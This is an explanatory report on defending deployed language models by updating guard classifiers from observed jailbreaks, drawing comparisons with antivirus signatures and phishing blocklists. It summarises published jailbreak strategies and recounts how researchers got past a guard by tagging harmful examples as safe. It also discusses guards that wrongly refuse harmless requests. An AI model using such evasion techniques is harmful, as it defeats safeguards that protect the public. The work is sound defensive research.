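# Continuously updated threat intelligence as a defense for deployed language models

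## How a defense built from observed attacks works

Companies deploy large language models as chatbots and, increasingly, as agents that read email, browse the web and operate other software. They add safeguards against misuse, but people keep finding ways around them. Some operators therefore collect attacks as they appear, turn them into rules, training data or stored examples, and update the running system, much as antivirus companies have long updated their products. The collected and analyzed information is called threat intelligence. Whether the approach works depends largely on how long an attack works before the defender blocks it.

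### Attacks, guards and errors

Suppose a bookshop's chatbot has one restriction, which is that it must not reveal how novels end. A customer asks for a short play in which a librarian reads the last page aloud, and the chatbot writes it with the ending included. This is a jailbreak, an input with which a user gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Another customer types that the shop's owner now wants every answer in rhyme, and the chatbot starts rhyming. This is a prompt injection, because the model has wrongly treated text as instructions, and it is direct because the customer typed the text. An indirect prompt injection arrives in something the model reads while working, such as a web page, email, file or tool result. For example, an author could hide an instruction in an online review for chatbots to praise the author's other books, and a customer who asked only for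 a summary of the review would also get the praise.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a jailbreak can be the goal of a prompt injection, and that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot becomes dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

The shop could use a guard classifier, a second model that reads every question and answer and blocks those that spoil a plot. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an overview of practice among the large AI developers, this can be a general-purpose model with a simple prompt asking whether a text is harmful, or a model trained for the job, which costs less to run on heavy traffic. A cruder defense is a signature, a fixed rule, such as a text pattern, that matches a known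 attack. A rule against any message containing both "librarian" and "last page" would stop the play above, but would miss a version that replaces the librarian with a bookbinder.

Guards and signatures sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes miss attacks. If the guard blocks ten of 1,000 harmless questions, including one about when the sale ends, its false positive rate is 1%. If it misses five of 100 attempts to get at an ending, its false negative rate is 5%. A stricter guard misses fewer attacks but blocks more harmless requests. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, even a 1% false positive rate means 10,000 wrong refusals for every million harmless requests a day. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, deliberately accepts some wrong refusals. For Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, it widened what it calls a safety margin, a band of mostly innocent cybersecurity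 requests that the guard blocks out of caution.

### What happens to a guard nobody updates

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how well a jailbreak detector works over time if it is not updated. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. Over nine months, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They then retrained the detector every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the updated detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with about 4% for the static one.

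The experiment probably overstates how well self-retraining works. The method works only while attacks change gradually, as they did here. People wrote the attacks by hand, the threat model assumes an attacker who ignores the detector, and about 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from resampling 76 prompts according to their popularity on one website.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results from live traffic. It describes a guard that the Chinese security company Sangfor put into production in March 2026 and then updated in rounds. The original guard missed 57% of harmful requests for help with gambling, a category its training had not covered. After an update aimed at that category, it missed about 1%. The original guard also failed ordinary users by blocking two thirds of harmless role-play prompts, a share that the relevant update cut to under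 2%.

In both cases, the defenders changed the guard but not the language model. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its built-in refusals are often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks, as Piet and colleagues observe.

### The update loop

Updating a system against a new attack takes five steps, the first of which is the hardest. Defenders notice the attack, confirm and rank it, generalize from it, test the resulting fix on harmless traffic, and release the fix.

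Confirming an attack means checking that it gets through and that a cluster of odd-looking conversations isn't just users taking up a new topic. Sangfor's security staff do this in about two hours, which includes writing a description and gathering at least thirty examples. Ranking determines which attack gets attention first. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that adds up four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it needs to become a working attack, and how easily others can get hold of it. Delays at this step come mostly from the need for human attention. A report waits until an analyst opens it, and the Frontier Model Forum calls manual review "inherently slow and difficult to scale".

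A fix that stops only the observed message does little, since the attacker can reword it. The defender either writes a signature for what variants of the message would have in common, or has a language model write many variants, a step called proliferation, and trains the guard on them. Sangfor's system produces some 4,000 training samples per threat. Half of them are harmless, and many of these share the style or topic of the attack, so that the guard does not learn to block all classical Chinese or any mention of poker. Generating the samples takes about five hours, checking them three, and training six. Failed attempts add time: two of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues followed needed a further stage of training, which took about eight hours each. Another attack, in a language that the sample-writing models handled poorly, defeated the system twice and went to human staff.

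Developers then test the updated guard on harmless traffic, because training it to block a new attack may also make it refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) reports that retraining a guard against weapons-related requests on new jailbreaks raised its false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. The evaluation took one or two hours, but assembling harmless traffic with reliable labels takes longer. Swanda, Chang and colleagues, who built such a system at the network company Cisco, note in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) that the test is unworkable if the label error rate exceeds the target false positive rate.

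Releasing a defense can take longer than engineering it. Cisco releases signatures quickly because fixed rules have predictable effects, but it allows several days to weeks for a new guard model. That time includes shadow deployment, in which the new version runs on live traffic without blocking anything, and a gradual migration of customers, with the old version kept available in case Cisco needs to switch back. Anthropic reports that building a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes, while putting it into production sometimes takes days.

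The hours Sangfor reports add up to about 16 per threat, or 24 with the additional training, compared with 40 to 90 when its staff did the work by hand. But the count starts when someone begins confirming the attack, so it excludes the time the attack had already been working, and it also excludes the release review.

### Why noticing is the hardest step

A guard can record the jailbreaks it blocks, but one that succeeds looks like any other answered question and may not stand out among millions of them. An attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking steps, or spread the steps over several accounts. Sometimes the form of the input isn't unusual either. AdaptiveGuard, an earlier self-updating guard that Ming and colleagues used for comparison, retrains only when an input looks statistically odd. Two kinds of misinformation that read like plain text never triggered retraining,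 so AdaptiveGuard never learned to block them.

Sangfor's remedy is to compare conversations by meaning. Its system measures how far each conversation is from the ten most similar ones in the training data, groups the most distant, and sends a group to staff once it has thirty conversations. This finds categories that nobody had named, but thirty such conversations must arrive before anyone looks, and an attacker who needs only one answer will never form a group.

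Monitoring after the fact starts instead from what the model produced. A classifier that works through stored conversations can be larger and slower than the guard, because no user is waiting for it. Piet and colleagues built a program of this kind that picks out conversations in which the model's answer was harmful and separates the user's message into the harmful request and the wrapping around it. The program then puts ten other harmful requests into the same wrapping, sends them to a small model and counts the kinds of harm in the replies. If there are five or more, it labels the wrapping a jailbreak. The method had a false negative rate of 4.1% at a false positive rate of 1%, which is worse than their retrained detector, but it caught machine-generated attacks that the detector missed, of a type the detector had not been trained on.

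This defense cannot catch a jailbreak if the first filter misclassifies its harmful answer as harmless. Piet and colleagues reply that a widely used jailbreak will eventually produce an answer that the filter flags. That is reasonable for attacks that circulate on forums, but much less so for one that its finder uses twice and keeps private. Storing conversations also reduces privacy, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges.

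Defenders learn of other attacks because people report them. One of Sangfor's customers, a bank, flagged gambling requests that the guard had let through. Companies also employ or invite red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and pay bounties to outsiders. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, one technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests, and hired vendors to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks offered there. Its February 2026 risk report still listed the bounty, the vendors and its offline monitoring. Outsiders may also find jailbreaks without being invited to look. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), US officials heard in June 2026, within days of Claude Fable 5's release, that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. Some attackers also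 publish their methods. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guard that periodically searches the preprint server arXiv for papers on jailbreaking language models and stores the major methods. All these channels depend on the person who finds an attack being willing to report it, or at least not minding if others learn of it.

How long a gap can go unnoticed is hard to measure, but one case gives an idea. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic discovered in 2026 that these filters had been off for 133 million conversations on platforms used by its contractors. The gap had lasted eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This was a missing safeguard, not an attack, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. But a company should find a fault in its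 own configuration more easily than a technique an attacker keeps secret, and this fault took most of a year to find. An outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms.

### The exposure window and what keeping pace means

The exposure window, W, is the time from when an attack first works to when the deployed system blocks it. It is the sum of the delays in the loop, including the time before anyone notices the attack.

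A simple model, meant only as an illustration, connects W to the pace of the attackers. Suppose working attacks appear at random, one every A days on average, and each stays open for W days. At any given moment an attack is open if it appeared within the last W days. The average number that did so is W/A, and for random arrivals the chance that there were none is e^(−W/A). The share of time with at least one attack open is therefore

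1 − e^(−W/A).

If a new attack appears every ten days, a two-day window leaves the system open about 18% of the time, and a twenty-day window about 86%.

Sangfor's figure of fifteen new threats in two months works out to about one every four days. By the formula, a one-day update would then leave some threat open 22% of the time, even if noticing and release took no time. If each threat also went unnoticed for a week, the figure would again be 86%, and training the guard faster would barely change it.

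The model assumes that attacks arrive independently, that the defender can work on any number of them at once, and that fixes keep working. The second assumption failed for Sangfor's manual process, which could handle three or four new threats a month when seven or eight were arriving. When that happens, the queue grows and W increases. The third assumption is the most doubtful, because an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defense, may need only V days to get around each fix. That attacker then has a working attack for W/(W + V) of the time, which is two thirds if W is two days and V is one.

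The harm a jailbreak does depends on more than how long it stays open. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which proposed this defense, warns that it may be inadequate where a single harmful output can directly do great damage. It suits cases where the attacker needs a jailbroken model for a long time, so that the fix arrives before the harm is complete. Anthropic relies on this point in its case for its weapons safeguards, since it expects someone trying to build a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

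Anthropic expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for these safeguards to be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". In the model, that share of 10% to 20% requires the average interval between such jailbreaks to be roughly 4.5 to 9.5 times the exposure window. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers in one to ten days. If the whole window were one day, Anthropic could meet its goal with a new public jailbreak about every 4.5 to 9.5 days on average. If the window were ten days, the average interval would have to be about 45 to 95 days.

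A defender keeps pace if W/A stays below a stated level, for attacks above a stated severity, at a false positive rate that users will tolerate. Without the last condition the task would be trivial, because a guard that blocks everything has no exposure window. W/A also has to stay below that level over time. If attackers begin to find working attacks twice as fast, the defender must halve W to keep the exposure window closed for the same share of time. If most of W is the time before anyone notices an attack, the reduction has to come from noticing attacks sooner.

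## Antivirus signature updates and what they achieved

Swanda and colleagues modeled Cisco's defense on malware protection, which relies on watching closely and responding fast, and doesn't promise to stop every attack. Antivirus companies have taken this approach since the late 1980s, so their record is the longest available evidence on how well it works.

### From signature files to cloud lookups

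An antivirus analyst usually runs a suspicious program on an isolated computer to see what it does. If the program is malicious, the analyst creates a signature that antivirus software can use to recognize it. The simplest signature is a hash, a short code calculated from every byte of the file. Two different files practically never have the same hash, so a hash almost never flags an innocent program, but it fails if anyone changes a single byte. The analyst can instead use a sequence of bytes from the part of the program that does the harm, perhaps with gaps that any bytes may fill. This catches altered copies that still contain the sequence, but it may also flag an innocent program that happens to contain it. The company therefore tests the signature on a collection of ordinary software before adding it to the list it sends to customers. The antivirus program on the customer's computer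 checks files against this list when the user opens or downloads them.

In the early years, customers received new signature files on disk every month or so. The internet made weekly and then daily downloads possible, but a daily file still leaves a gap of up to a day, plus the time each computer takes to fetch it. Cloud lookups remove most of that wait. When the antivirus program finds an unfamiliar file, it sends the file's hash to the company's servers, which return a verdict. Once the company adds a hash to the servers, every connected computer can use it within minutes, although noticing and analyzing the malware takes as long as before.

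### Malware that rewrites itself

Malware authors responded to signatures by making every copy different. A polymorphic virus encrypts its harmful part with a new key each time it spreads and carries a short routine to decrypt it. Each copy has a different hash, and the bytes an analyst would choose as a pattern are encrypted. Antivirus companies wrote patterns for the decryption routine until virus authors began to vary that too. The companies then built emulators, which run the beginning of a program in a simulated computer, wait for it to decrypt itself and search the decrypted code for known patterns. Metamorphic malware defeats this too by rewriting its own code in each copy. It might replace an instruction that adds two with a pair that each add one, or insert instructions that do nothing.

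Exact matching misses malware that nobody has reported, so companies added heuristics and behavior monitoring, which can catch it. Heuristics score a program on features common in malware, such as code that is mostly encrypted. Behavior monitoring watches a program as it runs. Ransomware, for example, has to replace the victim's documents with encrypted versions however it is written, and few legitimate programs do that to hundreds of documents a minute. Both methods have weaknesses that hash matching does not. Heuristics can flag legitimate installers, because some are encrypted, and behavior monitoring can act only after the program has started.

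The new methods still needed updates. Attackers can buy an antivirus product and revise their malware until the product fails to detect it, and they invent techniques that no existing rule describes. The security company CrowdStrike therefore sends new behavior rules from the cloud to its Falcon software, which monitors behavior on customers' computers. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), this lets the company respond to new techniques without changing the software.

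### How late the lists were, and how much they missed

The clearest measurements of delay concern phishing, in which a criminal copies a website, such as a bank's, and emails people a link to the copy. Browsers protect users partly with blocklists of known phishing addresses. Like a file of hashes, a blocklist matches only what somebody has already found.

Sheng, Wardman and colleagues (2009), in *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists*, tested eight anti-phishing toolbars on 191 phishing sites that were less than thirty minutes old. Most of the blocklists caught under 20% of the sites at the start. After twelve hours, they covered between 47% and 83%, depending on the tool. But 63% of the campaigns lasted less than two hours, so many of the later entries probably came too late to protect anyone. Two tools that used heuristics alongside their blocklists caught significantly more sites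 at the start.

A decade later, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) counted victims as well as sites in *Sunrise to Sunset*. Phishing pages often load images directly from the real company's servers, which therefore log the visit. Working with a large financial company, they recorded 4.8 million visits by its customers to phishing pages between October 2018 and September 2019. The average attack lasted 21 hours from first to last victim. Anti-phishing organizations detected it about nine hours after the first victim arrived, by which time more than 60% of the victims had visited. Browser warnings then cut the attack's success by more than half within two hours, but took seven hours to reach their full effect. The exposure window was therefore about 16 hours of the 21-hour attack.

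The true figure is probably worse, because the timing starts when a site appears in a feed of known phishing addresses, and sites that nobody detected don't count. The average also poorly represents the attacks that did most of the harm. The largest 10% accounted for 89% of the victims, and some stayed online for up to nine months. Their operators used evasion techniques such as cloaking, which shows a harmless page to any visitor that looks like a security company's crawler.

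No company sees every attack, so many buy or exchange feeds of attack data. In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of IP addresses (the numerical addresses of machines on the internet) and eight feeds of malware hashes every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. The feeds had little in common. In four of the six categories of IP feed, including spam and malware servers, over 97% of the addresses appeared in only one feed. The largest hash feed listed 944,257 files and shared fewer than one in 10,000 of them with the other seven.

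A small overlap could mean that each feed misses most attacks or only that the feeds cover different ones. Li and colleagues could check this for one kind of activity, scanning the internet for machines to attack, because they had access to a network telescope, a block of over 16 million mostly unused addresses where scanners show up clearly. In three months the telescope recorded scans from 20.7 million addresses, and all the scanning feeds together listed less than 2% of them. Even among scanners that had probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses, the feeds covered only about 10%. In most feeds, the typical entry appeared one to three days after the telescope first detected the scanner.

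Expensive feeds did not look much better in *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020), which compared two of the leading ones. Leading vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the feeds shared on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of their entries, depending on the type. When both listed the same item, the later listing came on average more than a month after the earlier one, although this rests on only 44 items. The low overlap may be partly because attackers use each file or address briefly, so two vendors can follow the same group and record different traces of it. A customer who blocks only what one feed lists would still miss the traces that only the other recorded.

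Customers seem not to mind much when a threat feed misses something. Fourteen security professionals interviewed by Bouwman and colleagues cared more about saving their analysts' time, and preferred small feeds with few false alarms. They had reason to worry about false alarms, since Li and colleagues found GitHub and Dropbox addresses on malware feeds and the Windows calculator among the files listed as malicious. Such errors spread when companies copy each other's entries, and an attacker can cause them deliberately by submitting false samples.

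### Two faulty updates

Fast delivery also leaves less time to catch a mistake. At 6 a.m. Pacific time on April 21, 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released signature file 5958. One of its signatures, meant for the virus W32/Wecorl.a, also matched svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run. On machines with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the antivirus program quarantined the file, and the computer shut down or restarted repeatedly.

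McAfee initially estimated that the update had affected less than half a percent of its consumer and business accounts. Among them were hospitals, universities and the chip maker Intel, according to AFP's *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls* (2010). The Internet Storm Center, a volunteer monitoring service, heard of organizations that had to close until their networks worked again. McAfee released a corrected file the same day, but many of the damaged machines had lost their network connection, so they could not download it and McAfee's tool for updating a whole company's computers could not repair them. According to DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, that tool also seems to have spread the bad file faster.

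eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* quotes McAfee as first saying that the update had passed its quality tests. A day later, the company blamed a recent change to the test environment. 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010), a blog post by an IT administrator who had attended a McAfee engineer's briefing, reports that an employee had altered the test environment to match a government defense customer's computers, and nobody changed it back. The altered tests did not show what the signature would do on Windows XP Service Pack 3. McAfee also could not quickly withdraw the file, because it had already copied it to many servers.

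McAfee promised automatic controls on changes to its tests, outside audits and three rounds of testing for every signature file, the last of them in its own IT department. Customers could give it a copy of their standard installation to test against. It also planned to make signature files easier to reverse, and to use its cloud lookup service to protect critical system files from false alarms. According to 404 Tech Support, McAfee advised customers to try each file on a few machines first or to delay it and "let somebody else suffer". If everybody delayed, a possibility the post raises, nobody would find a fault any sooner and every customer would be exposed to new threats for longer.

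The cloud service had its own failure in July 2013, when a problem on some of its servers made it flag harmless files in North America, according to 404 Tech Support (2013). McAfee stopped the false alarms by fixing the servers, without issuing a new signature file. But one customer told the SANS Internet Storm Center that deleted files could not be restored on machines that had since shut down.

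CrowdStrike's failure of July 19, 2024 was caused by a memory error in its Falcon security software, not by a wrong verdict. In February the company had added a new type of behavior rule to Falcon, for attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. A rule of this type could examine 21 values, but Falcon supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because the rules used in testing, and the first four released, accepted anything in the 21st position, so Falcon never read the missing value. On July 19 the company released two more rules, one of which required something specific there. The tool that checks rules before release was built to expect 21 values, so it passed the rule. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read the 21st value and read past the end of the list into other memory. Because Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system,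 the error crashed the whole computer.

A CrowdStrike update disabled millions of Windows devices on July 19, 2024 (The Hacker News, 2024). By July 29, CrowdStrike counted about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines online.

CrowdStrike had tested the new type of rule extensively, but it released individual rules because those tests had passed and it trusted the checking tool. It regarded a rule as configuration data, not code. Microsoft certifies each Falcon release, but this offered little protection because the certification covers only the rules that exist at the time. As at McAfee, the tests passed because they did not reproduce what customers' computers would do.

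Within about a week, CrowdStrike changed Falcon to check the length of the list before reading from it. The company now tests every new rule before release, not just the first of each type, and tests each field with specific values. Each rule goes to a small trial group and then to successively larger ones, and at each stage staff wait and watch for crashes and jumps in false positives. Customers can decide when and where to accept new rules, and two outside firms are reviewing the code. Staged release keeps a faulty rule from crashing all customers' computers at once, but each waiting period leaves the customers who receive the rule last exposed to new threats for longer.

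### How far the comparison with language models holds

Li and colleagues point out that hash feeds only add entries, because a malicious file will not become harmless later. A prompt is much less fixed than a program file, since an attacker can paraphrase it, translate it or spread it over several messages, and can have a language model do the work. Malware authors rewrite their code too, but each new version must still make the computer carry out the same harmful operations. A jailbreak only has to get a similar answer out of the model, and very different texts may do that. Confirming an attack is also less certain, because a model can refuse a jailbreak once and comply with the same words on the next try.

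Antivirus companies dealt with malware rewritten to evade signatures by watching what programs do, and operators of language models can do something similar. This works best for agents, because a monitor can look for actions such as sending a private file to a stranger, however the injected instruction was worded. A chatbot's output is harder to monitor because it is only text, which an attacker can ask for in encoded form or in harmless-looking pieces.

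Harmful and harmless prompts are also harder to tell apart than harmful and harmless programs. Antivirus companies can keep lists of well-known legitimate software and never flag it, as McAfee planned to do for system files. No comparable list of legitimate prompts exists, because people keep writing new ones, and a nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question about lethal doses. In this respect prompts are more like IP addresses than files. Li and colleagues give the example of Google's public address-lookup service, which both malicious and harmless software use, so blocking it would do more harm than good.

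The problem is worse because attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a guard classifier misses 5% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests, so more than nine in ten of its blocks are mistakes. Antivirus software has the same problem, but it uses a list of known good files to rule out most harmless files before it has to guess.

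Companies that host their own models can update the guard for all users at once, whereas antivirus companies depend on customers to install new versions. In July 2009, for instance, a faulty McAfee update appears to have crashed only computers with an old version of its scanner (Virus Bulletin, *Serious false positive hits users of old McAfee engines*, 2009). A faulty guard may refuse thousands of harmless requests, but it is easier to reverse than a faulty antivirus update, which can disable the computer that needs the correction. Attackers also have to test their prompts on the provider's own system, where the provider can record them, while malware authors can test privately against a purchased copy of an antivirus product.

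These updates do not prevent jailbreaks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot update the copies, and users can remove any guard that came with them. The antivirus comparison fails here because people install antivirus software to protect themselves, while the person running a downloaded model may want the harmful answer and have no reason to accept an update. The incentives are different for prompt injection, where the victim is usually the agent's operator. A company that builds an agent on open weights therefore has good reason to subscribe to an attack feed or an updated guard.

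The value of a late fix also differs between phishing and jailbreaks. A phishing attack is usually over within a day, so blocking the site on the second day achieves little, whereas a jailbreak can keep working until the provider stops it. On the other hand, Oest and colleagues found that fraud followed a victim's visit to a phishing site by about five days on average, which gave the financial company time to secure the account. A chatbot provider cannot take back a harmful answer that a user has already received.

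Another advantage of guard classifiers over signatures is that they can recognize wordings nobody has reported. Most of the blocklists that Sheng and colleagues tested initially missed over 80% of new phishing sites. The detector that Piet and colleagues left without updates missed only about 4% of jailbreaks, though the attacks it faced changed slowly, which makes the comparison more favorable to classifiers. Swanda and colleagues warn that such models often do poorly on new types of attack, but still consider them better than signatures at generalizing. They also note that most modern security products already rely on machine learning.

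However, updates are harder to test when a guard generalizes. A new signature affects only the files it matches, though these can include legitimate Windows files such as svchost.exe, whereas retraining a guard can change its verdict on any input. The advantage of generalizing is that the defender doesn't need to collect every wording of an attack before blocking it, and can begin the update sooner if the guard needs fewer examples to recognize the rest.

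## The Rapid Response benchmark: learning from one example

For language models, the defense described so far goes back to *Rapid Response*, a November 2024 paper by researchers from Anthropic, New York University and MATS, a training program for AI safety research. Peng and colleagues measured how many examples of a new jailbreak a defender needs before it can block the rest. They found that one can be enough, under conditions that favor the defender.

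Defenses meant to hold without updates had a poor record. People had publicly broken even the best of them within hours of release. In computer vision, a decade of work toward image classifiers that nobody can fool had produced thousands of papers but, in the words of the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, "limited progress". So Peng and colleagues proposed fast updates instead, and built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, to test whether an update blocks the whole class of jailbreaks that an observed one belongs to.

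### From one jailbreak to a thousand

All five defenses in the benchmark use proliferation. The defender gives a language model one successful jailbreak and a different harmful request, then asks it to write a new jailbreak that makes this request in the style of the example. In the bookshop example, the play in which a librarian reads out a last page would become a thousand plays, each revealing the ending of a different novel. A guard trained only on the original play might learn to block any mention of that novel. The thousand plays have little in common except the trick, so a guard trained on them is more likely to learn to recognize the trick.

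Peng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, write 1,000 variants for each jailbreak strategy. The model summarized how the example jailbreak worked, then wrote its own version. Because its training makes it likely to refuse such requests, the researchers also supplied the opening of its reply.

Many variants did not make the harmful request they were supposed to make. One should have asked for a bomb made from household items, but asked for a household device that would warn the neighbors in an emergency. The training sets contained about 1,000 variants per strategy, so the researchers seem to have kept such failures and labeled them as jailbreaks. Training on them could teach a guard to block harmless requests.

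### Five defenses

Guard fine-tuning retrains Llama Guard 2, a guard classifier from Meta, on the example jailbreaks, their variants and an equal number of harmless prompts. Training makes one pass through the data and changes only a small set of added weights. The researchers then adjust the score at which the guard blocks a prompt, so that the system refuses as many prompts as before. Without this adjustment, a guard could seem to improve by blocking more prompts of every kind.

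The embedding defense trains a much smaller classifier. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector x, a list of numbers, in such a way that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. Logistic regression then estimates the probability that the prompt is a jailbreak as

1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b))),

where w contains a weight for each number in x, and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b to fit the data, and each harmless prompt counts five times as much as a jailbreak.

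Another defense uses signatures written as regular expressions, which are text patterns such as "librarian", then any text, then "last page". Claude 3.5 Sonnet tries to write one for every jailbreak and every variant. A program checks that the pattern matches the jailbreak and none of a fixed set of harmless prompts. If the pattern fails, the program reports why and Claude tries again, up to five times. The system blocks any prompt that matches any of the patterns.

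The few-shot defense stores the attacks instead of changing the guard's weights. When a prompt arrives, the system finds the five stored jailbreaks or variants most similar to it and gives them to the guard as examples.

The last defense adds a short suffix after the user's prompt instead of using the guard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the suffix to remind the target model of its principles without telling it to refuse, then revises it until the model resists the jailbreak but still answers a harmless prompt. The system stores these suffixes and picks one for each new prompt based on the prompt's similarity to known attacks.

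### The attacks

The benchmark contains six published jailbreak strategies. For each strategy, the defense receives one or more successful examples, then faces new attacks of the same form and attacks of an unseen variant.

| Strategy | Observed form | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request until the target complies | Adds translated words, random characters and misspellings |
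| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a LaTeX table or Python script for the model to complete | Hides it in a paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to put a warning before harmful content instead of refusing | Also tells it to begin with a word of agreement |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads a conversation step by step toward the forbidden topic | Encodes the user's messages |
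| Cipher | Writes the request in a Caesar cipher or as character codes | Uses Morse code |

The attacks target OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 2 checks each prompt before the target model answers it. Each test set applies every strategy to 100 harmful requests that are not in the training set. The benchmark also uses WildChat, a collection of real queries to ChatGPT, to test whether the defenses block ordinary users' queries.

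Many-shot jailbreaking failed completely at first because the guard detected the harmful examples in the prompt. The researchers got past the guard by adding a note to each example saying that the message was safe. Because the guard is itself a language model, the note worked as a prompt injection against it. Many-shot jailbreaking still never worked on GPT-4o, so the researchers tested that model against only five strategies.

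### Results

With one example of each strategy, guard fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the observed forms and 93.6% on the unseen variants, averaged over the three models. About one in 240 of the observed-form attacks that had worked before the update still worked after it, as did about one in 16 of the variants. The 99.6% figure rests on very few successes, because the three models faced only about 1,700 attacks of the observed forms. Even if all of them had worked before the update, only about seven would have worked after it.

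Regular expressions reduced attack success on the observed forms more than fifteenfold after one example, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants. As with antivirus signatures, a pattern that matches a request hidden in a Python script may not match the same request in a paragraph. The embedding classifier also did much worse on the variants, while the suffixes sometimes did better on them than on the observed forms.

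Most of the success of fine-tuning came from the generated variants. After the guard was trained on 1,000 variants per strategy, about 1.3% of attacks succeeded, counting observed forms and variants together. In a control that repeated the one example per strategy until the training set was the same size, about 12% did. Proliferation roughly halved the attack success rate against regular expressions and the embedding classifier. It made little difference to the suffix attacks, which had succeeded against both fine-tuning and regular expressions without it.

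The number of variants mattered more than the quality of the model that wrote them. The models ranged from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Using the strongest instead of the weakest lowered attack success against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, though the improvement was not steady from one model to the next, and it barely helped the other defenses.

All five defenses refused more WildChat queries than the original system did, with fine-tuning showing the smallest increase. Peng and colleagues point out that this result may make fine-tuning look better than it is, because the retrained guard had learned from other WildChat queries and the original guard probably hadn't. WildChat is also an easy test, because two filters had already removed inappropriate content from the queries. The filters probably also removed many harmless questions about drugs, weapons or violence, which a guard is most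 likely to block by mistake.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark gives the defense a confirmed jailbreak, so it doesn't test whether a defender would notice one. Peng and colleagues assume that an operator can recognize a harmful answer after sending it but not in time to stop it. In the benchmark, a classifier built on Llama 3 labels answers as harmful or not, and its labels are treated as correct. The results are also measured in examples rather than hours, so they show that a defender can start work after the first example but not how long that example takes to appear.

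The researchers also fixed the variants in advance, so nobody studied the updated guard and looked for a way around it. An attacker who found that the guard now blocked tables and scripts would presumably try a crossword or a court transcript next, and keep trying until something worked. Peng and colleagues concede that attackers who know how the defense works may be able to exploit its peculiarities. They also note that in computer vision, existing attacks often defeated new defenses once someone had tuned the attacks. Their own results call for caution for the same reason, since nobody tuned the attacks against the updated guard.

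The benchmark also cannot show whether learning five of the strategies would have helped against the sixth, because the guard learned all six together. Successive versions of Sangfor's guard give some indication. Ming and colleagues score them by F1, which is out of 100 here and falls when a guard misses attacks or blocks harmless prompts. On jailbreaks that hide a request in mathematical symbols, the original guard scored 58. Five updates against other threats, two of them also jailbreak techniques, raised this to 69. The update against the technique itself raised it to 97, so most of the improvement came from having seen the attack.

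Anthropic is more optimistic in its 2025 safeguards report. It says that defending against one category of jailbreak can also protect against entirely new ones, and it expects its system to become more robust as it fixes more jailbreaks. The two findings may be compatible. Sangfor's guard has to handle many kinds of harm. Anthropic's weapons guard covers a narrow range of topics and checks the model's answers as well as the prompts, so it may detect a dangerous answer however the attacker obtained it.

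### When a late fix is good enough

Peng and colleagues name several conditions for rapid response to work in practice, and an AI company can influence some of them. It can pay for reports of jailbreaks, prepare procedures for releasing updates quickly, and spend more on generating variants. Monitoring helps most if the majority of people who find jailbreaks mean well and use the same techniques as attackers.

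The main condition, that a single failure does limited harm, depends instead on the attacker's goal. Suppose an attacker needs n answers, gets r of them a day, and can do little with an incomplete set. The project takes n/r days. If the attacker starts as soon as the jailbreak works, the fix comes in time only if

W < n/r,

where W is the exposure window. Sixty answers at two a day take thirty days, so a ten-day window would end the project after a third of the answers. If the attacker can ask all sixty questions in one evening, the same window is useless.

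The defense also benefits when people first test a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model swear, because the company may then notice it before anyone uses it for something dangerous. A careful attacker with a serious purpose would have good reason to avoid such tests.

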